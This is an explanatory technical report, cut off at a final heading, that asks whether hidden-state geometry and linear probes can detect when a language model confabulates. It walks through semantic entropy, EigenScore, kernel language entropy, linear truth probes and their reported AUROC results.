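# Can the Geometry of Hidden States Reveal That a Model Is Confabulating?

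## What is confabulation, and what does the geometry of hidden states mean?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a list of probabilities. The text is nearly always fluent but sometimes false, and researchers call the false output hallucination. Checking every claim against an outside source is slow, and for some questions no source is available. Some researchers therefore try to flag bad answers using the numbers a model computes while answering. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, which form clouds of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers hope that the cloud for a false answer has a different shape from the cloud for a true one, perhaps wider or filling more dimensions.

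### Hallucination and confabulation

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), uses "hallucination" broadly to mean fluent text that is either factually wrong or unsupported by the evidence. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia hallucinates by making a factual error. A model also hallucinates if it is given a passage about plastic pollution and sea life and answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, because the answer strays from the passage, whether or not the claim is true.

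Confabulation is a narrower term than hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random seed that determines how a model's words are sampled. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, false statements that serve to earn a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These may look the same as confabulations to a user, but Farquhar and colleagues hold that they have different causes and need separate treatment.

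Repeated errors are common enough to be a problem for detectors that measure disagreement among answers, because in these cases there is none to find. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a repeated error as one where the model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. The paper counts these errors in open models released in 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. Repeated errors also seem particular to each model. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

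Unfortunately the vocabulary is unsettled. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. By their count 40% used the word for any factual error, 35% only for confident ones, 21% for output unfaithful to a source and 4% for output that contradicts itself. They then define confabulation in a way that comes close to reversing Farquhar's. For them it is an error that survives every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib slip would therefore be a semantic illusion, and a misconception that the model repeats every time, which Farquhar and colleagues exclude, would be a confabulation. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

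The two senses overlap when a model gives a different wrong answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues give an example that seems to fit, a question about the function of the protein STARD10. In one sampled answer the protein regulates the cell's skeleton, and in another it regulates an enzyme in meiosis.

Official American usage is wider than either. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for confidently presented false content in general, which makes it nearly a synonym for hallucination. This report uses Farquhar's sense, which is more useful for a question about geometry because an experimenter can check whether an answer is arbitrary by asking the question again and comparing the answers.

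### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The pieces of text that a model handles are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the one token alone. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, both parts add their output to what is already there:

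new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the running total after that layer. In Llama-2-7B, which several of the early geometric studies used, the hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the most recent token into probabilities for the next token.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of text that mixes Hindi and English, recorded 33 vectors at each chosen token of Llama-3.1-8B, one for the embedding and one for each of the 32 layers. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token answer produces 660 vectors, or about 2.7 million numbers. The amount of data varies with the model and the length of the answer, and *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) starts from this difficulty. Every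 detector has to discard most of the data, and a geometric score reduces it to a single number.

It matters which hidden states a study discards, starting with the choice of token. The code-mixing study took hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and at the last token of the answer. A signal at the end of the prompt would predict confabulation before the model answers, while a signal at the end of the answer would detect it only after the text is finished.

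Researchers also use "embedding" for a single vector that represents a whole answer, and they build that vector in different ways. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state of the answer's last token at the middle layer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements their method, averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens and uses the last layer by default.

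Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head produces an attention map, a table with one row per token showing how much weight that token gives to itself and to each earlier token. Some methods called "geometric" use these maps and ignore the hidden states. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested one called the attention score, which averages the logarithms of the map's diagonal entries and so measures how much tokens attend to themselves. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) turns the map into a network, with tokens as nodes and attention weights on the links, then measures how separate the answer's tokens are from the prompt's. If such a score works, that is evidence about attention, but it doesn't show whether the hidden states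 of a wrong answer have an unusual shape.

### Three different point clouds

A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many such points form a cloud with a size and a shape. In the literature, "the geometry of hidden states" is used for at least three largely unrelated clouds.

The tokens within a single answer form one kind of cloud. Each token contributes a point, so a longer answer makes a bigger cloud. Yeats and colleagues tested the hidden score, a measure of this cloud's volume that Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as part of a method called LLM-Check. Computing the score takes only one answer and one pass through the model.

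Another is the set of vectors from several sampled answers to one question. Chen and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times, turned each answer into one vector and measured how spread out the vectors were, a measure they called EigenScore. Spread can't be measured from a single answer, so the *OpenHalDet* version returns no valid score for fewer than two.

The last cloud is made of answers to many different questions. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) had Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and took one hidden state per answer, at the last token. They used the distances from each state to its 500 nearest neighbours to estimate the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions that the data fill around that point. The estimate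 for one answer therefore depends on which other answers are in the collection.

These are easy to mix up because their formulas look alike. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both EigenScore and LLM-Check in nearly the same way, as logarithms of a determinant, and only the points that go into the matrix differ. But that difference determines what a result can mean. Confabulation concerns what happens when a model is asked the same question again, and only the cloud of repeated answers measures that directly. When an answer is arbitrary, its tokens might spread out more, or it might sit in a more complicated neighbourhood, but these are guesses about how models work, and each needs its own evidence.

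### Eigenvalues as spread

Several of these scores are computed from eigenvalues. For a flat cloud of points, the largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the cloud stretches furthest, meaning the average squared distance from the centre along that direction. The other eigenvalue is the variance along the direction at right angles to it. In more dimensions there is one eigenvalue per direction, but a cloud of ten points can spread along at most ten directions, however many dimensions the space has.

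Suppose one cloud has eigenvalues (1, 1) and another (1.9, 0.1). The total spread is 2 in both. The first cloud is round and the second is a thin cigar. EigenScore and the hidden score tell them apart because they average the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

- Round cloud: (ln 1 + ln 1) / 2 = 0
- Cigar: (ln 1.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = (0.64 − 2.30) / 2 = −0.83

One thin direction is enough to lower the average. The average also depends on the cloud's size. Doubling every distance in the round cloud changes its eigenvalues to (4, 4) and raises the mean logarithm to 1.39. A higher score may therefore come from a rounder cloud or a larger one.

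In EigenScore, if ten answers mean the same thing, their vectors nearly coincide and most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. Zero has no logarithm, so Chen and colleagues add 0.001 to each eigenvalue, and each direction with almost no spread then contributes about −6.9 to the sum of logarithms. If the answers differ in meaning, their vectors spread in more directions and the score rises. *OpenHalDet* uses base-10 logarithms, which turn −6.9 into −3, so raw scores from the two versions are not comparable. The hidden score does not subtract the vectors' mean first, so the distance of that mean from zero also affects the result.

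### How to grade a detector

Papers in this field nearly always report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one.

Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than two. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses AUROC because the measure needs no cut-off and does not shift with the proportion of wrong answers in a test set. However, it does not tell a user which cut-off to use for flagging answers.

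An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. Yeats and colleagues found that the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.00 on replies that contradicted themselves, which is a perfect ranking in reverse. Flipping the score's sign would fix that case, but it would also reverse the ranking for replies cut off too early, where the same score reached 0.97 or more in two of three subjects. Tan and colleagues found a milder reversal with semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.36 on repeated errors. Those wrong answers agreed perfectly by construction, so they could look safer than right answers whose samples varied a little.

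### Who wrote the answer?

To study the hidden states behind wrong answers, researchers can get examples through free generation or teacher forcing. In free generation, the tested model writes its own answers, and people or another program then label them as right or wrong. In teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies the text and runs the model over it only to record the hidden states.

Yeats and colleagues used teacher forcing. They wrote a template that answers "What is 46 × 53?" with 2438, made false versions by shifting the number, and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over both. This gives fine control, since a true and a false answer can differ in only one number. They argue that the hidden states are a fair stand-in for natural ones because the model has no sign that the text came from elsewhere. A hidden state does depend on the text so far, not on who wrote it, but a planted number may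 be one that the model would almost never have produced. A score that rises on such a number could be measuring how improbable the text is, whereas a confabulation is an answer that the model itself sampled.

Studies use "teacher-forced" in different ways. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use it for test sets that place answer text in the prompt, where the wording alone can reveal the label. The code-mixing study also calls its method teacher-forced, but it runs the model over the model's own earlier answer, so its results belong with those from free generation.

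Whether geometry can reveal confabulation depends on three questions. The first is whether there is a signal at all, meaning an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on answers that the model wrote itself. The second is whether the signal is specific to confabulation. Chen, Yin, Farquhar and their colleagues all labelled answers only as right or wrong, so a high AUROC in their tests could come from errors of any kind. Tan and colleagues separated the kinds. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for errors that the model repeated, which gives an idea of what specificity looks like. The third question is whether the signal holds on new data. For each result, Yeats and colleagues reported the best of the model's 32 layers. The best layers were near the top of the stack for arithmetic and mostly around the middle for history, so someone with new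 questions and no labels would not know which layer to use.

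## Do repeated answers scatter when a model confabulates?

By definition, a confabulated answer changes when someone asks the question again. This change is hard to measure because a model also varies its wording when it has the right answer. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. A useful score has to rise when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. It also has to stay low for right answers, which the definition does not guarantee.

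### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure the change in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges entailment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group.

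In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers that fall in a group. Suppose ten answers form groups of 5, 3 and 2. Then, in nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms):

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

H is 0 when all ten answers agree, since there is one group with p = 1, and reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its tokens, averaged so that long answers do not look improbable just because of their length. The two versions performed about equally well, so the method also works on models that return only text.

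In their main test, Farquhar and colleagues gave six open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. They sampled an extra answer at a low temperature (a setting that favours the most likely words), treated it as the model's best attempt, and used GPT-4 to compare it with the reference answer.

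Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final hidden state.

These figures include errors of every kind, so Farquhar and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulation. They also infer that confabulation accounts for a large share of all errors, because the classifier could in principle detect other kinds and still did worse than their method. This inference is weak, because the classifier had only 400 training examples from each question set, and a better-trained one might have outperformed the method.

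The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The year alone doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### What later tests found

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replicated the result under similar conditions, using the same five question sets with four models of about 7 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged 0.786 across the 20 pairs of model and question set, almost exactly the original figure.

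Semantic entropy has done worse in other studies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports scores between 0.657 and 0.778 on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, found an average of about 0.62 for semantic entropy over 28 pairs, but their test put it at a disadvantage. They graded every distinct answer in a sample, whereas semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so it cannot rank a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. That limitation matters to someone choosing among several answers, but it is irrelevant to whether confabulated answers scatter.

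### EigenScore: distance between hidden states

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and treats any two as either the same or different, so "apple" is as far from "granny smith" as it is from "house". The geometric versions use distances between answers instead of groups, so a small disagreement counts for less than a large one.

EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, takes its distances from the hidden states of the model under test. For K sampled answers it is

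EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI), where Σ = ZᵀJZ

Each column of Z is the hidden-state embedding of one answer. J is a centring matrix, and Σ is the resulting K × K covariance matrix, whose entries show how closely each pair of answers aligns. I is the identity matrix, and α, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite. The log-determinant of a matrix is the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, so the formula gives the average of those logarithms.

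The centring works in an unexpected way. J subtracts from each embedding the average of that embedding's own numbers, and leaves in place whatever the ten answers have in common. Ten identical answers therefore still produce one large eigenvalue. In one of the paper's examples the eigenvalues are 5.23 and nine copies of 0.001, for a score of (0.72 − 9 × 3)/10 = −2.63. (The arithmetic shows that Chen and colleagues computed these scores with base-10 logarithms.)

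The choice of embedding matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that the middle layers of LLaMA-7B worked best, and that the earliest layers and the last did clearly worse. The last token's hidden state also worked better than an average over all the tokens.

Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and compared EigenScore with simpler scores. The table shows each score's AUROC for LLaMA-7B. Lexical similarity measures word overlap among the same ten answers, and perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer are under the model.

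| Question set | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

EigenScore's lead is largest on the two datasets where answers tend to be longer, and it disappears on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. This makes sense if hidden states help mainly because they are less sensitive to phrasing, since very short answers vary little in phrasing. Some of the lead may also come from answer length itself.

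The comparison with semantic entropy is less reliable. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues report 0.712 for EigenScore and 0.649 for semantic entropy, but they took the semantic entropy figure from another paper instead of running the method. The EigenScore figure is also well below the 0.804 in the table, perhaps partly because this comparison used five answers per question instead of ten. Grading also affects the scores. When they raised the word overlap required for an answer to count as correct from 0.3 to 0.7, EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.764 to 0.835.

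### Distances from an entailment model

Two methods from 2024 use the mathematics of distance but still get their distances from an entailment model.

Semantic Density scores each answer separately. Qiu and Miikkulainen imagine a space in which answers with the same meaning coincide, unrelated answers lie about 0.71 apart, and contradictory answers lie at opposite points, 1 apart. An answer's density is the average of 1 − distance² over the other sampled answers, with more weight on the probable ones. If one of three equally probable samples agrees with the answer, one is unrelated and one contradicts it, the density is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

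Qiu and Miikkulainen use an entailment model to compute distances in this space. The squared distance between two answers is the estimated probability that they contradict each other plus half the estimated probability that they are unrelated. They decided against text embeddings because most embedding models measure similarity of meaning poorly. Semantic Density had the best AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and question set they tested. With Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, it scored 0.866, against 0.662 for semantic entropy, though part of that gap comes from the answer-by-answer grading described above.

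In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) keep one score per question. They link the sampled answers in a network, with stronger links where the entailment model detects agreement, and turn the network into a similarity matrix scaled so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1. The score is −Σ λ log λ, the semantic entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of group probabilities.

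Two equally weighted answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.33. Identical answers would score 0 and unrelated ones 0.69. If every similarity is either 1 or 0, the score can reproduce semantic entropy exactly, so Nikitin and colleagues call their method a generalisation of it.

Nikitin and colleagues tested kernel language entropy on 12 models, using the same five question sets as Farquhar and colleagues, and it beat semantic entropy in most cases. With Llama 2 Chat 70B, its best version averaged 0.79 and semantic entropy averaged 0.70. But Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 at every model size, including 70 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, while Nikitin and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller model. The graders also differed, so the comparison is rough, but kernel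 language entropy may have been compensating for a weaker judge. In the 2026 tests by Raveendran and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.786 and kernel language entropy 0.766.

### Embedding Semantic Entropy

Raveendran and colleagues drop the entailment model. They attach the question to each answer, so that an answer like "London" has context, and pass the text through a sentence encoder, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. They then group the ten embeddings with K-medoids, a clustering method in which the centre of each group is one of the answers, so a person can read the answer that represents each group.

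The number of groups affects the entropy directly, so the method tries several numbers and applies tests of cluster quality:

- It rejects any clustering that contains a loose group, meaning one whose members lie too far from their centre on average.
- It computes the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the looseness of the groups with the distance between their centres. For two groups with a looseness of 0.1 each and centres 0.8 apart, the index is (0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.25. Lower is better.
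- It stops adding groups once the index improves only slightly.

The last step is to compute the usual entropy over the groups. Embedding Semantic Entropy had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 pairs of model and question set, but its average was only 0.005 higher than that of semantic entropy (0.791 against 0.786). That gain is far smaller than the uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04 on each individual result.

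Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two thresholds for each pair using answers already marked right or wrong, whereas semantic entropy needs no such labels. Their results therefore support the claim that embeddings can replace the entailment model with little loss of accuracy, but not that they detect errors better.

The procedure as described keeps all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise starts with two groups. Ten paraphrases of one correct answer would therefore have some entropy, whereas grouping them with a good entailment model would give zero.

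The sentence encoder is also a separate model from the one being tested. In this family of methods, only EigenScore measures the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. The others show that disagreement in meaning predicts error, but they reveal little about what happens inside the model.

### What distance gets wrong

EigenScore and Embedding Semantic Entropy use distances between answers to measure degrees of difference without an entailment model. But two answers can lie close together and still contradict each other. An encoder is likely to place "1965" and "1969" near each other because both are years and they differ by one digit, but they cannot both be right answers to the same question. In the ideal space that Qiu and Miikkulainen describe, they would sit at opposite points.

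The results for Embedding Semantic Entropy may show this problem. It did worse than semantic entropy in only 4 of the 20 pairs, and three of those were on the arithmetic set, where the answers are numbers. The differences are at most 0.014, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Distance can also make answers that agree look as if they disagree. Chen and colleagues print the ten answers that LLaMA-7B gave to the question of when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin. Nine give 1969 and one gives 1965, but the phrasing ranges from just "1969" to a full sentence about the Roman Missal, and the EigenScore is −1.59. The EigenScore is practically the same, −1.61, for a question about who said "I will not go quietly into the night", where the printed answers name five different people, including Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley and Robin Williams.

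Grouping the answers by the year or person they name gives entropies of 0.33 and 1.52. On these two questions, EigenScore seems to have reflected phrasing about as much as meaning. Each embedding comes from the answer's last token, so an answer that ends in "1969" and one that goes on to mention the Second Vatican Council may have embeddings that are far apart even though they give the same date.

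### When a model repeats its mistake

All these scores depend on disagreement among the samples, so when a model gives the same answer every time, they cannot show whether that answer is right. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-7B was asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, and it correctly answered "electors" every time. In another, it was asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, and it answered the Detroit Red Wings every time, though the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Both sets of answers scored −2.63, well below the −1.74 threshold above which Chen and colleagues flagged an answer.

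Wrong answers do not always scatter. When Li and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. Across the four models and two question sets that Tan and colleagues tested, semantic entropy scored at least 0.82 on errors that varied and at most 0.54 on errors that the model repeated.

Hidden states carry some information about repeated errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify answers from the hidden state of the last token. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the network scored 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.79 on repeated ones. They then ran Qwen2.5-14B over the same answers and combined the two models' hidden states, which raised the score on repeated errors to 0.87. A measure of scatter can't capture this information because it depends only on the differences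 between samples.

Chen and colleagues tried to make repeated errors scatter by cutting off the most extreme values in a late layer while the model generates, on the theory that these values make it overconfident. This raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points. They did not score repeated errors separately, so the improvement may have come from other errors.

Li and colleagues instead retrained the models on many rewordings of each correct answer to make their answers vary more. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.732 to as much as 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the rewordings, raised it to 0.803, so the variety accounts for only about a third of the gain. In one of the other tests, training for variety lowered the score slightly.

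Whether a detector should flag a consistent error, such as the Red Wings answer, depends on the detector's purpose. Farquhar and colleagues do not count consistent errors as confabulation, so by their definition a detector should ignore that answer. Chen and colleagues set out to detect hallucinations generally, so for them ignoring it is a failure. A user who wants to know whether to trust an answer would probably want the error flagged too.

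A harder version of the problem remains even if we change the definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. But a model could lack the knowledge and still answer consistently. When asked who sang on Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky", LLaMA-7B repeatedly named Freddie Mercury (it was Clare Torry). We can't tell from the samples whether the model had learned a false association or had no idea and settled on the same famous singer each time.

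Whether an error counts as repeated also depends on how the experimenter samples. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.95. Ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time, and fifteen about 46%, so the same error may count as repeated in one experiment but not in another. Lower temperatures also make repetition more likely, because they favour the most likely answer. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues at 1, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as repeated would probably have varied at the higher setting.

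### The cost of sampling

These methods check one answer by generating several more, usually ten. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that Semantic Density lost little accuracy with only four samples, but EigenScore kept improving up to about 15.

Entailment checks require further computation. Checking all 45 pairs of ten answers in both directions takes 90 judgements, although semantic entropy needs fewer because it compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. EigenScore needs no entailment checks. Chen and colleagues report that calculating the score takes 0.06 seconds per question, which is negligible compared with the time spent generating the answers. However, it requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold.

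Checking longer texts takes much more computation. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Resampling whole sentences didn't work, because one version might describe a person's family and the next a career. Instead, they generated six questions for each claim and three new answers to each question, or 2,700 answers for 21 paragraphs. The method beat both alternatives they tried, but few services have enough computing power to run it on everything they produce. Semantic entropy probes try to estimate the entropy from hidden states without the repeated sampling, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way to get the same signal with less computation.

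## Can a linear probe tell a wrong answer from a right one?

Unlike EigenScore and semantic entropy, which are fixed formulas, a linear probe has to learn from examples of right and wrong answers. A researcher collects hidden states from many answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for the direction that best separates the two groups.

### How a probe is built

The usual recipe has four steps:

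1. Let the model answer a large set of questions and mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
2. Choose one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer, and record the hidden state h there for every answer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w · h + b). The list w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts w and the constant b until p is close to the labels.
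4. Record the same hidden state for a new answer and compute p.

The points where w · h + b = 0 form a flat surface, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The direction w is perpendicular to that surface, and an answer's score depends only on how far its hidden state lies along w.

A simpler kind of probe needs no fitting. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) sets w to the average hidden state of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, and measures positions along w from the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with right answers averaging (4, 6) and wrong ones (1, 2). Then w is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 4). A new answer at (4, 5) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, which is positive and so on the side of the right answers.

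A successful probe is evidence that right and wrong answers lie mostly on opposite sides of a plane. This difference in position is independent of differences in spread or dimension. A plane can separate two round clouds of equal size that sit side by side, even though they have the same spread and dimension. If wrong answers surrounded the right ones like a shell around a ball, the two groups would differ in spread, but no plane could separate them.

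Finding the plane requires answers labeled right or wrong. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually split 4,000 labeled answers perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its score on answers outside the training set is evidence that it can tell wrong answers from right ones.

### True and false sentences

Early probes mostly read sentences that the tested model had not written. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They built most of them from tables: a true sentence gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1, and its false partner borrows 34 from another row. They ran two models over the sentences and trained a classifier on the hidden states, a method they called SAPLMA. (The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers,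 so SAPLMA is not strictly a linear probe.)

Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier trained on embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%, so the wording alone seems to have revealed little about whether a statement was true. They also tested the classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. Accuracy on these reached at most 64% with the standard cut-off, though the best AUROC was 0.76.

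In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued more directly that a plane can separate true statements from false ones. They used very simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. When they plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

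In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the direction that separated true from false statements was reversed between "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that probes like SAPLMA fail on sentences containing "not", and Marks and Tegmark got better results on negated sentences by including negations in the training data.

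They also checked whether the probes were simply detecting probable text. Negated sentences can test this, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sentences, so the truth probes were detecting something besides probability.

In a further experiment, they added the truth direction to the hidden states of false statements and asked the model for a verdict. The difference-of-averages direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way to the verdict it gave on true statements, while a direction from logistic regression on the same data moved it 33%. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text moved it 70% of the way, so the 85% result is weaker evidence about truth than it first appears.

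*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why training on next-word prediction would produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, then telling true from false helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model, trained on data with this property, first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line.

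### The exact answer token

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied freely generated answers instead of prepared sentences. They had four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, without a set length, and labelled most answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference. They then trained linear probes at every layer and at many tokens.

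The signal was strong at the end of the question, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the "exact answer tokens". In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford", since changing them would change whether the answer is right. A second language model finds them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses the same idea and used GPT-4o to locate these tokens, with 96.6% accuracy.

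The table gives AUROCs for two of the four models. The last row is a baseline that needs no training. It uses the lowest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) among the exact answer tokens.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
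| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Probing the exact answer token instead of the last token adds up to 18 points here, so a study that probes only the last token may badly underestimate what the hidden states contain. The probe outperforms the plain logit by a large margin for Mistral and a small one for Llama.

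Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but the scoring counted a reversed ranking as a success, and the probes rarely beat the logit score. The probes transferred better between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as different collections of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific encodings of truth and no universal one.

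In another experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe applied to the hidden state of a single answer identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. It was much worse at identifying questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. One hidden state therefore contains a good deal of information about whether the model would answer differently if asked again.

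### Semantic entropy probes

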